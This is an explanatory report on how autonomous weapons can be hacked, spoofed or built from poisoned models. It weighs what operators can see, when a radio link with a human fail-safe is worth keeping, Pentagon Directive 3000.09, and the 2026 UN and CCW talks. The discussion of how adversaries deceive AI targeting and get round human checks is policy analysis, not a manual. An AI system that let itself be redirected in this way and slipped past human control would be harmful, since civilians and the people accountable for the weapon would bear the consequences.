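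What operators can see matters even more than how much time they have. According to the paper, people can recognise adversarial attacks that algorithms cannot, but operators cannot detect a poisoned model in real time. Both claims can be true, depending on what the operator sees. An operator who sees the camera image may notice that the "tank" is a bus, whether a printed pattern or poisoned training data caused the error, but one who sees only a red symbol on a map cannot. If a counterfeit signal has shifted the drone's position, even a clear picture may not help, because the operator may see a real warehouse and mistake it for the one on the target list.

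Scharre is therefore right about an operator who has at least a minute and some information the enemy has not touched, such as a separate map of hospitals or a call from nearby troops. That operator would probably refuse to attack their own base. But his critics are right when the operator has only seconds and sees only what the deceived weapon reports. Approval then adds little protection and may make the attack look better checked than it was.

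### The radio link

Jamming makes autonomy attractive because a remotely controlled drone has little use once its operator loses contact. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this the strongest military argument for autonomous weapons, but points out that losing contact also removes the human fail-safe. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone left out the antenna, so they ruled out a takeover by radio but gave up that fail-safe.

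A small formula shows when the link is worth having. Let k be the chance that an enemy takes over the weapon through the link, and a the chance that an enemy compromises it some other way, such as through its camera or during maintenance. Let r be the chance that an operator with a working link notices the problem and stops the weapon in time, and j the chance that the enemy jams the link. Keeping the link reduces the expected harm if:

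k < a × r × (1 − j)

Suppose a is one in a thousand and r is 50%. If the enemy jams the link on 20% of missions, keeping the link is safer as long as it leads to fewer than four takeovers per 10,000 missions. If the enemy jams it on 90% of missions, the limit falls to 0.5 per 10,000. The link therefore loses most of its safety value under heavy jamming, which is also when commanders most want autonomous weapons. The formula still overstates the link's value, because an enemy who has compromised a weapon has a particular reason to jam the link before anyone can intervene.

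Designers can choose how a weapon behaves when it loses contact with its operators. If it attacks unless ordered to stop, jamming prevents the operators from calling off the attack. Designers can instead require a regular signal for the weapon to continue, so that jamming stops it, though the owner then loses the benefit of autonomy. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive took the cautious approach for semi-autonomous weapons on drones. If they lost contact, they could select only targets that an authorised person had already chosen.

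Russia and Ukraine have partly avoided the dilemma with small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the operator can watch and steer the drone until the end of the flight. But the cable can snag or break, and it is far too short for long-distance attacks like those in which drones strayed over the Baltic.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, requires designers to include safety features, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity that match the harm an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further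 instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

These rules and the requirement to resist spoofing cover most of the technical safeguards described above, but the directive does not say how many attempts at deception a weapon must withstand or how different its sensors must be. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

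The 2023 text was still current policy in April 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. It is an internal directive, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, although a law passed in 2023 requires it to report any change within 30 days. But the pressure on the people who apply the directive has changed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for adoption at "wartime speed", and he had already begun deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office. The requirement to test against an adaptive enemy is much less useful if few people are available to play that enemy.

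Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes doing some of these checks before the contract. Suppliers would have to demonstrate robustness and list the known ways their model fails. This would help with the weak contracts that GAO criticised, but it would not reveal a backdoor the supplier did not know about.

### The UN group's text

The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) has no clause on hacking or spoofing, but one of its prohibitions could cover some cases. It would forbid using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. If an enemy regularly redirects one type of drone in a particular area, the owner can hardly claim to anticipate where those drones will strike there. The argument for applying the prohibition is weaker when the deception is new and unexpected. The draft also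 asks states to test weapons in realistic simulations, reduce automation bias, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

States weakened the text in the last week of talks. On 2 September 2026, Mexico asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat and welcomed wording on predictability, explainability and traceability, according to a United Nations transcript. The final report contains none of those three terms, as Human Rights Watch found, and no longer refers to design and development. Removing design and development matters for manipulation because designers decide which sensors a weapon has, how it checks its orders and what it does when it loses contact, and an operator can do little about these in the field.

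The chair also dropped a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. The chair did not mention hacking or spoofing when later summarising the final report for the United Nations committee preparing the November conference. The report's general measures to reduce risk may cover interference, but each state would then decide how much protection is enough.

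The final report could help because it describes an autonomous weapon by what it "is capable of" doing, not by its purpose or main function, as the chair explained shortly before the group adopted the text (United Nations transcript). A drone that normally waits for approval would therefore count if its software could also attack unaided. This suits weapons that might be hacked, since an intruder could switch on a mode that the owner never meant to use. The chair added that a weapon still counts if people choose only a class of targets and the software picks among them. By that standard, a drone that people send to a petrol station to find a propane tank would probably qualify.

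Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations. It also said that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant human control of a weapon.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. The members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president told reporters (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will recommend whether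 the result should be a binding protocol, Anews reported.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

Russia had told the preparatory committee in September that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States has rejected even the phrase "human control". In March 2026 it proposed replacing it with "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, and argued that stricter wording would go beyond existing law and could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. The difference matters when a weapon is deceived, because a commander could launch a drone in good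 faith and with care but have no means of stopping it, whereas "human control" suggests that somebody can stop it.

China and Britain stood between these positions and the campaigners'. China supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate everyone could accept. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus and keep the work based on the law of war. Austria had warned that another round of discussion without negotiations would not settle the remaining disputes.

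The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Its August working paper, ICRC (2026), had recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A battle tank is military by nature, but a petrol station becomes a military objective only through its use or location. The second rule would have kept propane tanks off the target list at Zaporizhzhia. An enemy could still make a bus look like a battle tank, but could no longer harm civilians just by moving the weapon's search area to a place with civilian fuel tanks. These rules would give less protection against an intruder who could rewrite the target list.

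Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members in favour of negotiations. By early September the number was 70 of the 128, a majority. After the conference, the campaign called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

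Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. States banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties are stricter than anything the CCW's members could agree on, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require its members to build in limits and defences against spoofing, but it would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons.
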